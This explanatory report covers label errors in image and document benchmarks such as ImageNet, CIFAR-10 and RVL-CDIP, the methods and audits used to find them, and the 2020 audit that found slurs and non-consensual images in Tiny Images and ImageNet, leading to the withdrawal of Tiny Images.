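The most obvious error is a wrong label. One ImageNet picture of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", and one of a feather boa is labelled "quill", even though "feather boa" is also an ImageNet class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that the people who checked ImageNet judged one class at a time, and a label can look plausible on its own but wrong beside the alternatives. For some pictures, no ImageNet class is correct.

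Other pictures show several objects but have only one label. More than 75% of the ImageNet pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes. The label "desktop computer" is correct, but a model that predicts "monitor" is marked wrong.

Classes can also overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook", and nobody can tell from a picture which label is correct.

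Finally, some pictures are unclear enough that people disagree about them. The CIFAR-10H project collected about 50 votes on every picture in CIFAR-10's test set. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study from Meta, Guo (2026) counted a label as wrong if the most common vote was for another class, which was true of 0.8% of the pictures.

### How a program picks out suspicious labels

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a program to choose which ones people should check. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) describe in *Confident Learning*. It compares each label with the predictions of a model that was not trained on that picture and so cannot have memorised its label. To get these predictions, researchers split the dataset into parts, train on all but one, predict the labels of the part left out, and repeat until every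 picture has a prediction.

Suppose eight pictures have the labels "cat" or "dog", and the model gives these probabilities:

| Picture | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| D | cat | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| E | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| F | dog | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| G | dog | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| H | dog | 0.85 | 0.15 |

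The program sets each class's threshold to the average probability the model gives that class over the pictures with its label. For "cat" this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.70, and for "dog" it is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.50. Separate thresholds allow for the model generally giving higher probabilities to cats than to dogs.

The program then assigns each picture to the class whose threshold it reaches, or to the most probable of them if it reaches several. A, B and C count as cats, and E and F as dogs. D has the label "cat" but counts as a dog, because its dog probability of 0.85 is above the dog threshold of 0.50, and H has the label "dog" but counts as a cat. G reaches neither threshold, so the program leaves it out. A cruder rule that always chose the more probable class would have counted G as a cat.

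The program uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. It counted three cats and one dog among the pictures labelled "cat", and two dogs and one cat among those labelled "dog". Four pictures are labelled "dog", so it scales the second pair of counts up to 2.67 dogs and 1.33 cats. The estimate is therefore 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 wrong labels. For each picture, the program then subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the given label, and flags the pictures with the lowest results. It flags D and H, which both come to −0.70, but not G, which comes to −0.10.

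People then look at the flagged pictures. If they decide that D and H both show dogs, only D's label is wrong.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the picture's true category. A leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the method treats every leopard picture as equally likely to be mislabelled. It also needs most labels to be right, because the model was trained on them.

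### Errors in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. They showed each flagged example to five workers on Mechanical Turk, who said whether they saw the given label, the label suggested by confident learning, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. For very large sets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples. ImageNet's true test labels are not public, so the researchers used its validation set, as most people do.

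| Image dataset | Test pictures | Flagged | Share of checked flags that people confirmed | Labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (quick sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 75% | 10.12% |

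On average across the ten datasets, people confirmed 51% of the flags, and 3.3% of the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, four out of five flagged labels were correct, so a program that changed every flagged label without human checks would have introduced more errors than it fixed.

The workers agreed on a different class for only 18 of the 54 confirmed errors in CIFAR-10. For 4 they chose neither label, and for the other 32 they reached no majority. In CIFAR-100, they agreed on a different class for 318 of the 585 confirmed errors.

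Confident learning also does poorly at identifying the pictures that people find ambiguous. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 labels the method flagged did not match those that people considered doubtful.

All these counts are lower bounds, because nobody had checked the labels that the program did not flag. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 pictures, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with 5 seconds for the crowd workers. The experts judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. The program had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, so it had missed errors in about 14% of the set, and the estimated total rose to about 20%.

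That total includes many true but incomplete labels. Of the unflagged pictures, 16% had a fault, including 9.1% that showed both the labelled class and another one. Leaving such pictures out of both the flagged and unflagged groups lowers the total to about 11%, close to what a complete relabelling of ImageNet found five years later.

### Relabelling ImageNet

In 2020, Beyer and colleagues at Google made the best-known early attempt to relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. They had a group of models propose labels for each picture, and kept the original label if every model agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 pictures, five people judged each proposed label, and a picture could end up with several. The researchers discarded the 3,163 pictures left with no label. A model's answer then counted as correct if it matched any of the picture's labels.

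Judged by the new labels, the original labels were right for 90.0% of pictures and the two best models for 90.5%. Progress also looked slower among the stronger models. Each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones for the weaker half of the models, and 0.51 for the stronger half. Some of that slowdown is natural as scores near their ceiling, but part of it came from models learning the labellers' habits. A model that recognised everything in a picture of a desktop computer and picked one valid label at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time.

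Two years later, *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per image. Nearly half of these supposed mistakes were not mistakes, and 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, the most thorough relabelling so far. Seven trained annotators in Prague, who could see suggestions from several models, worked through groups of related classes, rewrote unclear class definitions and drew a box around each object that stood out. They revised their rules repeatedly as new problems turned up, and they are still checking their work. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Another ImageNet class was right for 8.3% of pictures, and no ImageNet class was right for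 3.8%. A third of the pictures showed more than one class.

The table gives ten models' accuracy on the 48,114 pictures that contain at least one ImageNet class, with each model's rank among the ten.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 1 to 1 |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | 2 to 2 |
| EffNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | 3 to 5 |
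| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | 4 to 3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | 5 to 7 |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | 6 to 4 |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% | 7 to 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 8 to 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | 9 to 9 |
| Gemma 4 | 69.48% | 74.87% | 10 to 10 |

The general-purpose language models at the bottom gained 5 to 6 points. The SigLIP models, which learned from captions, gained 2 to 3, and the four classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels gained 1.2 or less. Part of the gain comes from accepting several answers per picture. The suggestions the annotators saw may also have biased the new labels in favour of models that learned from captions.

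Even so, EVA-02 seems to have learned some of the errors. Its score on the original labels is too high to have come only from correctly labelled pictures, so it must have given the wrong original label for at least a third of the 4,150 pictures where the annotators found a different class. The same calculation gives no such minimum for GPT-5.4.

Test sets built on ImageNet's classes have similar problems. Volkov and colleagues counted the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed with each other but not with the label, allowing for how often the two models are wrong together on ImageNet. They estimated that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels are wrong in ImageNet-V2, a replica that Recht and colleagues built, and at least 433 of the 7,500 in ImageNet-A, a collection of hard pictures.

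### Pictures that every model gets wrong

When models score too well on a test, researchers often build a harder one from the pictures that models still get wrong. Models may get a picture wrong because it is hard or because its label is wrong. Guo measured how often each happens by running 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet on its validation set and checking the results against ReImageNet.

All 66 classifiers failed on 1,892 pictures, and 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. (The 11.1% is slightly below the 12% above because Guo set aside pictures that the annotators were unsure about.) Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what someone building a hard test would want.

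The share of wrong labels among the surviving pictures depends on three quantities:

share wrong among survivors = (share wrong in the whole set × share of wrongly labelled pictures that survive) / share of all pictures that survive

The filter keeps 3.8% of all pictures, and 61% of those are wrongly labelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. So the share of wrongly labelled pictures that survive is (61% × 3.8%) / 11.1%, or about 21%. By the same reasoning, fewer than 2% of correctly labelled pictures survive. A stricter filter removes correctly labelled pictures much faster than wrongly labelled ones. Each time the number of survivors halved, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4.

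The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10, where models rarely misclassify a correctly labelled picture. The strictest filter left 13 pictures, and 7 of them had wrong labels, compared with 0.8% of the whole set.

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels vary between datasets. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed versions. About half of them come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the answers that the test accepts. For ImageNet-A, one person who labeled pictures blind estimated that 10% of the dataset's labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. People had picked out clear pictures of single objects after the filtering, which probably kept the share of wrong labels down.

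A filter like this works about as well as a program built to find label errors. Of the 1,892 pictures whose labels received the lowest average probability from the classifiers, 58% were mislabeled. The researcher proposes relabeling such pictures before treating them as hard examples.

### A dataset that people checked in full

Every audit described so far relied on models to choose or suggest labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had people inspect all 400,000 labels in a dataset of scanned documents. RVL-CDIP contains pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice, and it is the standard test for programs that classify documents. Its makers never published definitions of the categories, so the auditors wrote their own. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years checking the pages, and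 the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted.

The auditors found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Pages that fit no category accounted for 5.2 percentage points, pages that belonged in another category for 3.8, and pages that fit several for 1.5. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. Most of the letters they relabelled became memos. They admit that the line between the two is often unclear, so auditors using different definitions would get a somewhat different total.

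The best published score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, or 480 mistakes on the 40,000 test pages. The audit moved 1,166 test pages to a different category. If its corrections are right, the top model gave the wrong original label for at least 686 of those pages.

The auditors could not rerun that model, but they tested others. LayoutLMv3, a strong model that reads both the text and the layout of a page, gave the original wrong label for 76% of the 1,166 pages and the corrected one for 16%. A much simpler program that used only the words on the page gave the original label for 57% and the corrected one for 35%. The wrong labels follow a pattern, which the stronger model had learned more thoroughly.

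Confident learning fails here for the same reason. A model trained on memos labeled "letter" confidently predicts "letter" for such pages, so the wrong labels don't look suspicious. The method found only 10.5 to 22.8% of the wrong labels, and it estimated an error rate of 2 to 6% on a test set where the reviewers had faulted or doubted 11.8% of the labels.

#### Errors in the training set

A network trained on Tiny Images search words could do well although half of them were wrong, because most of those errors had little in common. The label errors in RVL-CDIP are more alike, and they lowered the accuracy of models trained on them. Every model that the auditors retrained on corrected labels scored 2.2 to 2.8 points higher on the corrected test set. The gains were much larger on 1,002 documents from other sources, where models that used only the page image improved by 10 to 16 points. LayoutLMv3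 rose from 83.7% to 97.2% on those documents, mostly because it had been misclassifying handwritten pages.

Label errors in ImageNet's training set reduce accuracy less. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training pictures whose labels did not match a strong model's predictions, which raised a standard network's accuracy on the original test labels from 76.9% to 77.8%. When training ran more than three times as long, removing them raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4%.

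### When wrong labels change a ranking

A model's measured accuracy combines two things:

measured accuracy = (1 − ε) × a + ε × m

Here ε is the share of test labels that are wrong, a is the model's accuracy on correctly labelled pictures, and m is how often it repeats a wrong label. If ε is 10%, a model whose m is 20 points higher than another's gains 2 points of measured accuracy over it. If ε is 0.54%, as in CIFAR-10, it gains only 0.1. Wrong labels can therefore reverse a ranking only if the models are close in accuracy, the errors are common, and one model repeats them more often than the other.

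On RVL-CDIP, correcting the test labels changed which of two models scored higher. Under the original labels, LayoutLMv3 beat a simple linear classifier, which used the words on the page and features from SigLIP, by 94.8% to 93.1%. With the test labels corrected, the classifier led by 94.8% to 94.6%. When both models were also trained on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 led again, but only by 97.5% to 97.1%, so the original labels had exaggerated its advantage about fourfold.

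The evidence for a reversal on ImageNet is weaker. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the order of 34 models changed drastically only on the 1,428 pictures for which the crowd workers had agreed on a different label. On those pictures, correcting the labels moved a large network called NASNet from first place to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last to first.

The researchers then asked how common such pictures would have to be for a smaller model to come out ahead overall. They removed correctly labelled pictures at random, which raised the share of originally mislabelled ones. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when that share reached about 9%, up from 2.9%. At the crossing point, the larger model's lead on ordinary pictures exactly cancels the smaller model's lead on the others:

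0.91 × (larger model's lead) = 0.09 × (smaller model's lead)

The smaller model's lead on the mislabelled pictures must therefore be about ten times the larger model's lead on the rest.

The way the researchers chose those pictures probably favoured some models. They used a ResNet-50 to flag possible errors in ImageNet's labels, and a corrected label had to be the one this network predicted, so networks that behave like it have an advantage. ResNet-50 itself came second on these pictures. The researchers reported a similar reversal between two networks on CIFAR-10, but it is based on only 18 pictures.

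Rankings were also stable in other tests. When Recht and colleagues scored networks on one of their new ImageNet test sets, allowing five guesses per picture, none of the 13 best moved by more than one place. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a comparison on ImageNot, a dataset built to differ from ImageNet, in which six methods that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains. Guo compared the rankings of 103 models before and after correction on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, where nearly a third of the pictures have no correct answer. The agreement between the rankings was 0.93, where 1 means identical, so about 96% of pairs of models kept their order. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

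These comparisons mostly cover models that differ widely in accuracy, and such models keep their order even when a tenth of the labels are wrong. Rankings of models with similar accuracy are less reliable. In the ReImageNet results, the models ranked third to seventh on the original labels were within 2.2 points of each other, and all five changed rank on the new labels.

CIFAR-10 has too few label errors to affect most comparisons, such as those between training methods that reach about 94% accuracy, but the errors can affect comparisons between the most accurate classifiers. The best classifier in Guo's tests misclassified 0.8% of the test set, which is also the share of labels that disagree with most human voters.

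## What did the 2020 audit find, and how had it got in?

Two auditors found that Tiny Images used racial and misogynistic slurs as labels for thousands of pictures, including photographs of people. The slurs came from WordNet, which lists offensive words because people use them, and nobody removed them before the collection program began searching for pictures.

The slurs used as labels are a different problem from the labelling errors that distort test scores. An annotator can correct an error by changing "pier" to "suspension bridge", but a slur is never a correct label for a picture of a person.

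Prabhu and Birhane's *Large Image Datasets* appeared in late June 2020. Its subtitle calls such datasets a possible "pyrrhic win" for computer vision, meaning a victory whose losses outweigh its gains. Vinay Prabhu was chief scientist at UnifyID, a Silicon Valley privacy start-up, and Abeba Birhane was a doctoral student at University College Dublin. By their account, nobody had examined Tiny Images this way in the 12 years since its release. A peer-reviewed version followed at a computer vision conference in January 2021.

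### What they checked in Tiny Images

Only a small part of the paper is about Tiny Images. The auditors listed every noun with the number of pictures under it, picked out offensive nouns, and looked at samples of their pictures. They ran no software over the pictures. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), reprints the results. It includes a chart of picture counts for some of the offensive nouns and the first 25 pictures under each of four slurs, one against Black people and three against women.

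Nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the racial slur, according to VentureBeat. That is almost twice the average of 1,056 that the search engines had supplied per noun. VentureBeat also mentions two labels that would accuse anyone pictured of a sex crime. Those words have a legitimate use in news reports, but a photograph found by searching for them could just as easily show a detective, a lawyer or a victim.

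The counts are the number of pictures the search engines returned for each word. They are higher than the number of people labelled with it, because even for ordinary words for people, fewer than half of the pictures matched the word. One of the three insults is also the ordinary word for a female dog, so some of its pictures presumably show dogs. The thesis charts only some of the offensive nouns and gives no total.

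### Why the slurs were on the list

A dictionary that left out slurs would be a poor record of the language, so dictionaries for people include them with a warning. WordNet similarly has tags for how a word is used. In *Taboo Wordnet*, Choo and Bond (2021) counted these tags in version 3.0 and found the one for disparaging words 40 times, the one for ethnic slurs 12 times and the one for obscenities 9 times.

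Choo and Bond call this tagging "fairly hit and miss". A slur against Japanese people has the tag for disparagement but not the one for ethnic slurs, and one obscene word has no tag even though it is defined as obscene. The tags covered 50 words, while the two linguists marked 1,512 as offensive after going through WordNet themselves. Their standard was broad (it includes "lunatic" and every kind of criminal), but a filter that relied on WordNet's own tags would still have missed most of the offensive words.

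Searching WordNet's definitions for "offensive" and "obscene" would have worked better and caught many slurs in a few minutes, because WordNet generally gives an insulting name for a nationality its own entry under the neutral word and defines it as an offensive term.

The search engines received only the word, with none of this information. A search for a slur probably returned a photograph because somebody had written the slur next to it or in its file name. The program then saved the slur as the picture's label, and neither of its filters checked what the noun meant.

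According to Fox News, the dataset's makers gave the number of nouns as 53,464 in their withdrawal letter, which is the count for the online mosaic made from the dataset. The auditors' list has 75,846 rows, the same as the number of nouns Torralba and colleagues had searched for.

The makers could have found the slurs by reading the list of nouns. At two seconds a word, this would have taken about 42 hours, and the offensive words are easy to recognise. They said in their letter that the dataset was too large, and its pictures too small, for people to inspect easily. This is true of the pictures: at one second each, 79 million would take about 22,000 hours. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (Biderman and Scheirer, 2020) is too generous to the makers when it describes the slurs as reflections of internet culture that were "unavoidable" with this way of collecting.

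We can only guess how much of the dataset had such labels. If all 1,512 words on the linguists' list had been among the dataset's nouns, each with the average number of pictures, they would account for about 1.6 million pictures, or 2% of the collection. The true share is probably lower, because the list is broad and may include words that aren't nouns.

### The WordNet effect

The auditors call it the "WordNet effect" when a dataset takes its categories from WordNet and inherits its faults. ImageNet's team had already judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive and planned to remove them. The auditors also found traces of the effect in Tencent ML-Images, a Chinese company's collection of 18 million pictures in about 11,000 categories. At least 315 of those categories, nearly 3%, were doubtful.

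Checking the pictures by hand, as ImageNet's makers did, does not solve this. For an insulting category, a worker has to judge whether the person in a photograph fits the insult, and careful checking attaches the word more firmly to that person's face. Dataset makers have to check the words themselves, when they decide which ones to use.

### The census of ImageNet

Most of the paper surveys a different dataset, the 2012 competition version of ImageNet, which has about 1.33 million training and validation pictures. The auditors wanted to know how many people were in it, and whether any pictures were pornographic or taken without the subject's consent. They published the results with their code and a one-page summary they call a dataset audit card.

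The auditors first ran InsightFace, a set of programs that find faces and estimate each person's age and gender. It found 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures. A second program, DEX, found 132,201 people in the training pictures alone, but it was more likely to detect people who were not there. The auditors conclude that people make up 8 to 10% of the dataset, a figure they got by dividing the number of people by the number of pictures. The share of pictures with a person in them is lower, about 6.3% by the InsightFace count. Both figures may miss people whose faces are hidden.

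InsightFace classed 73,746 of the people as men, with an average age of 33, and 26,840 as women, with an average age of 26. The auditors put little trust in these figures. They call inferring gender from someone's appearance in a photograph scientifically flawed, and warn that the technology carries a high risk of abuse. They also admit to a "moral paradox" in using such software for an ethics audit.

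Their own comparison of the two programs supports the warning. InsightFace's and DEX's counts of people in each class had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.72 for the balance of men and women and to 0.57 for average age. The counts are therefore fairly reliable, but the findings that depend on gender are less so, including the finding that ImageNet's cellos, flutes and violins tend to appear with women and its drums and trumpets with men.

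#### The pictures confirmed by hand

The auditors could not look through all 1.33 million pictures, so they used a third program to decide where to look. It estimates the probability that a picture belongs to each of five types, three of them sexual. They added those three probabilities for each picture and averaged the sums over each class. Five classes of clothing stood out, and the software estimated that the people in all five were mostly young women.

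These classes held roughly 7,000 pictures. Five volunteers, three men and two women, sorted them by hand and kept only those on which all five agreed. The main text and the audit card give 62 confirmed pictures, but the appendix gives 61, with no explanation for the difference. The confirmed pictures all fell into four categories, covering pornography and photographs taken without the subject's consent.

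That is about 0.9% of the pictures the volunteers looked at. The count is a minimum for ImageNet as a whole, because the search concentrated on about 0.5% of the dataset and one dissenting volunteer was enough to exclude a picture. The 0.9% rate can't be applied to the rest of the dataset, because the software had picked the classes where such pictures were most likely. The judgement also depends on context. One picture with nudity was by an art photographer, though the auditors note that possessing it would be a crime in some countries.

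The auditors also found infants or other children in at least 30 classes. Some of these, such as cribs and bibs, consist largely of pictures of infants.

### Which findings belong to which dataset

More than 80 outlets covered the audit, by Birhane's count, and some of them attributed the ImageNet findings to Tiny Images. VentureBeat reported that Tiny Images contained photographs taken under women's clothing without their consent, but the auditors had confirmed such photographs only in ImageNet. Biderman and Scheirer repeated the claim in a research paper. Lero, the Irish research centre where Birhane worked, also confused the two datasets. It announced that all the images in the datasets examined came from seven search engines, but only those in Tiny Images did.

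The mistake is understandable, because the paper's abstract highlights pornographic pictures in ImageNet and does not mention Tiny Images, while the news that week was that Tiny Images had gone offline.

| | Tiny Images | ImageNet (2012 competition version) |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | Number of pictures under each noun, and the first 25 pictures under each of four slurs | All pictures by software, and about 7,000 by hand |
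| Main finding | Slurs used as labels, one with nearly 2,000 pictures | 61 or 62 pictures that were pornographic or taken without consent |
| Pictures with people | About 18 million (23%), from the makers' own estimate | 83,436 (6.3%), counted by software |
| Children | Not surveyed | Present in at least 30 classes |

Tiny Images may well have contained pornographic pictures and photographs taken without consent, since its makers kept whatever the search engines returned. In their letter, they acknowledged "offensive images" as well as derogatory labels. But the auditors did not search Tiny Images for such pictures, so their work does not show how many it contained.

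### The harms the auditors describe

#### No consent

The auditors list six families of large picture datasets, including Tiny Images, ImageNet and Google's Open Images, and count no pictures in any of them as obtained with consent. They based this count on how the makers collected the pictures, taking them from websites and search engines without contacting anyone, and did not survey the people shown. In one case, the auditors also confirmed with the person who had uploaded some photographs of children to Flickr that Open Images had used them without consent.

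They argue that research on photographs of people should require informed consent, as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Helsinki Declaration of 1964 do for medical research. American universities have ethics boards that enforce such rules, but Biderman and Scheirer explain that most machine learning research is exempt because it analyses data that already exists. This exemption is odd for a dataset like Tiny Images, because the researchers gathered the data themselves.

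Counting pictures can't settle whether a photograph already online needs the same protection as a medical record, because that is an ethical question. The argument for protection is stronger when someone adds a label, because a person who agreed to have a photograph on a web page did not agree to appear in a research dataset under an insult.

#### Finding people by their faces

Some search engines accept a photograph of a face and return other pictures of the same person. The auditors used them on pictures from ImageNet and identified some of the people, most of them women, whose photographs had been taken without their consent. They included teachers, medical professionals and academics.

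The auditors did demonstrate this, but nobody else can check how often it worked. They withheld the number of cases and all details because publicity might have led people to look for the victims. They emailed the dataset's curator about one example. They name blackmail as the main danger, which is plausible, but they describe no case in which someone used ImageNet for it.

They did not try this on Tiny Images. A face in a 32-by-32-pixel picture is probably too small for such a search, but the makers also stored the web address of each full-size original, so anyone with those records could have opened the original if it was still online.

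#### What a Creative Commons licence permits

Some dataset makers, such as those behind Open Images, use only photographs with a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse a work without asking. The auditors argue that this confuses the photographer's permission with that of the person in the photograph. The photographer grants the licence as the copyright owner, and the person pictured may not even know about the licence.

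A 2007 dispute shows the difference between a photograph's copyright licence and the consent of the person in it. Virgin Mobile used a photograph of a schoolgirl from Flickr in a billboard advertisement. The photograph had a Creative Commons licence, but the girl had not agreed to appear in an advertisement.

This is the auditors' best-supported argument, because Creative Commons, which wrote the licences, agrees with them. It stated in 2019 that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". The point does not apply directly to Tiny Images, whose makers describe no check on licences and had neither copyright permission nor the consent of the people pictured.

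#### Larger and more secret datasets

The auditors also blame ImageNet's success for a culture in which researchers treat photographs of strangers as free raw material. Their main example is JFT-300M, a Google dataset of more than 300 million pictures in about 18,000 categories. Google had used it in widely cited research without publishing a description of how it was made. One dataset's influence on a whole field is hard to prove, and the auditors offer examples rather than a test. They do credit ImageNet's makers with keeping their dataset open to inspection. Tiny Images was also open, and outsiders could find the slurs because anyone could download it.

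### Did the slurs affect any models?

Birhane told Lero that linking pictures to slurs builds prejudice into AI systems, and that people could lose opportunities or be labelled as criminals as a result. The makers of Tiny Images accepted in their letter that such data contributes to harmful biases. Neither they nor the auditors compared a model trained with the offensive labels to one trained without them, and no one else appears to have measured the effect.

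Prabhu and Birhane cite measured failures in other systems. Programs that detect pedestrians made more errors on people with darker skin, and programs that classify gender made the most errors on darker-skinned women. These studies are good evidence that recognition systems can treat groups of people unequally, but they did not test the effect of slurs in the labels.

Their paper has two experiments involving models, both on ImageNet. In the first, they used an online art tool to make one picture from three ImageNet classes, two of which contained pictures they considered unethical. They asked volunteers to comment on the result, and none guessed what had gone into it. The auditors compare this to a blood diamond, which looks like any other diamond. The comparison is about moral responsibility, but the experiment shows only that viewers could not tell where the picture had come from.

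The second experiment measured accuracy. For each class, the auditors compared the number of people in the training pictures with the number in the validation pictures, then chose the 25 classes with the highest ratio. Two standard networks, ResNet-50 and NASNet, did worse on these classes than on the rest, by more than chance would easily explain. But each class has only 50 validation pictures, so the ratio depends on a few people. The 25 classes may also be harder for other reasons. The auditors present the experiment as an aside for colleagues who care only about accuracy.

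The slurs in Tiny Images probably reached few models. Most later researchers either replaced the search words with hand-checked labels, as in CIFAR-10, or used only the pictures. The makers' own matching program did use the search words, but a single slur would rarely have decided its answer. About one picture in 40,000 was labelled with the most common slur that the press reported. If those pictures were spread evenly, one would appear among a new picture's 80 neighbours about once in 500 searches, and it would add only one vote for the slur and one for "person".

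A model trained to choose among all 75,062 nouns, however, could label a picture with a slur, because the list included slurs. The dataset was large and free to download, so people could have trained such a model, and nobody kept a record of everything they did with their copies.

Some of the harm does not depend on training a model. In their letter, reported by VentureBeat, the makers wrote that offensive pictures and derogatory terms alienate part of the research community, including the people it was trying to attract. A Black student who downloaded Tiny Images in 2015 to learn about object recognition could have come across the slur in the list of labels.

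## Was withdrawal the right remedy, and did it work?

Withdrawal partly worked. It ended the official distribution of Tiny Images, and the makers plainly told people to stop using the dataset, which few makers of withdrawn datasets have done. But it could not recall copies already downloaded, and it made further audits harder. A few weeks of reading would have been enough to remove the slurs from the labels, so the best reason to withdraw the whole collection was the pictures, especially the millions showing people who never agreed to be in it.

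### From a promised repair to a permanent withdrawal

At the end of June 2020, the technology news site The Register contacted MIT about the audit. Torralba apologised and told the site that the makers should have screened the material by hand. According to Robitzki, who covered the story for the news site Futurism, Torralba said they had taken the dataset offline to remove the offending images and categories.

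Torralba, Fergus and Freeman went further in a letter they posted on Monday 29 June. They formally withdrew the dataset and said they would not put it back online.

The makers gave two reasons for the withdrawal. The first was practical. In their letter, which The Next Web reprinted, they argued that the dataset was too large, and its pictures so small that people can have trouble recognising what they show, so checking by hand, "even if feasible", would not guarantee the removal of every offensive picture. The second reason was the harm such pictures do. Besides the biased systems and alienated colleagues already described, the makers said that prejudicial images hurt efforts to make computer vision more inclusive and ran counter to their own values, VentureBeat reported.

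Robitzki writes that MIT gave up only after trying to screen the pictures. The letter mentions no such attempt, and MIT could not have made a serious one in the few days between the audit's appearance and the letter.

### Was the dataset really too large to check?

Looking at every picture for one second would have taken eleven people a year of full-time work, but one person could have read all the nouns in two and a half weeks, even at five seconds each. The makers' practical reason is therefore fair for the pictures but weak for the words.

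The obstacle was money, even for the pictures. Several people voted on each of the 14.2 million pictures in the full ImageNet and on the many candidates they rejected. ImageNet's makers had probably paid for more judgements than a single pass through Tiny Images would have needed.

The argument about picture size is stronger, though the makers had chosen 32 by 32 pixels because people could still recognise most scenes at that size. In their tests, people correctly named about 80% of the objects they attempted. If the collection held 10,000 offensive pictures and a reviewer missed one in five, 2,000 would remain. A second reviewer would catch some of those, but fewer than four in five, because a picture that is unreadable to one person is often unreadable to the next. The makers were right that checking could not guarantee a clean dataset.

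But a guarantee is a very high standard, and nobody held ImageNet to it. Workers had checked ImageNet's pictures at full size, yet the auditors still found 61 or 62 that were pornographic or taken without consent, and the dataset stayed online. Prabhu and Birhane argue that these pictures would never have got in if the instructions had told the workers to reject them.

Screening only the words would have left a good deal behind:

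- **Offensive pictures under harmless nouns.** The search engines could return pornography for an ordinary word. The makers had also removed repeats only within each noun, so a photograph deleted from under a slur could survive under another word.
- **Harmful labels that are not slurs.** A word for a criminal or a member of a religion is not an insult in itself, but only 44% of the pictures under words for people matched their word. Many people in the collection therefore had a label that was false about them.
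- **People who had not consented.** About 18 million pictures showed someone, under all sorts of nouns.

The makers could also have deleted all the nouns they used as search words and kept the pictures. This would have barely affected most later research, including the work on adversarial training and on detecting images unlike the training data, because it ignored those words. It would have removed every slur and false label, but any offensive pictures would have remained.

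### The repair of ImageNet

A 2020 SFI press release, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library*, presented the withdrawal as the result of Birhane's research. The auditors had asked the makers to remove only the offensive noun classes, as ImageNet's makers had promised to do a few months earlier. Where a category was worth keeping but its pictures were not, they suggested replacing the pictures with photographs of people who had consented and been paid. They acknowledged that only rich institutions might be able to afford such datasets, and that the people who sold their pictures might mostly be poor.

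*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes ImageNet's repair. Like Tiny Images, ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, but when its makers built it in 2009, they removed every category whose definition contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". Some slurs got through because WordNet does not mark all of them and an acceptable category can include an offensive synonym.

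Ten years later, twelve graduate students from four countries read through the 2,832 categories of people. They flagged any category that was a slur or an obscenity, or that could cause offence when applied to the wrong person, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. They did not grade how offensive each word was. This process removed 1,593 categories, more than half.

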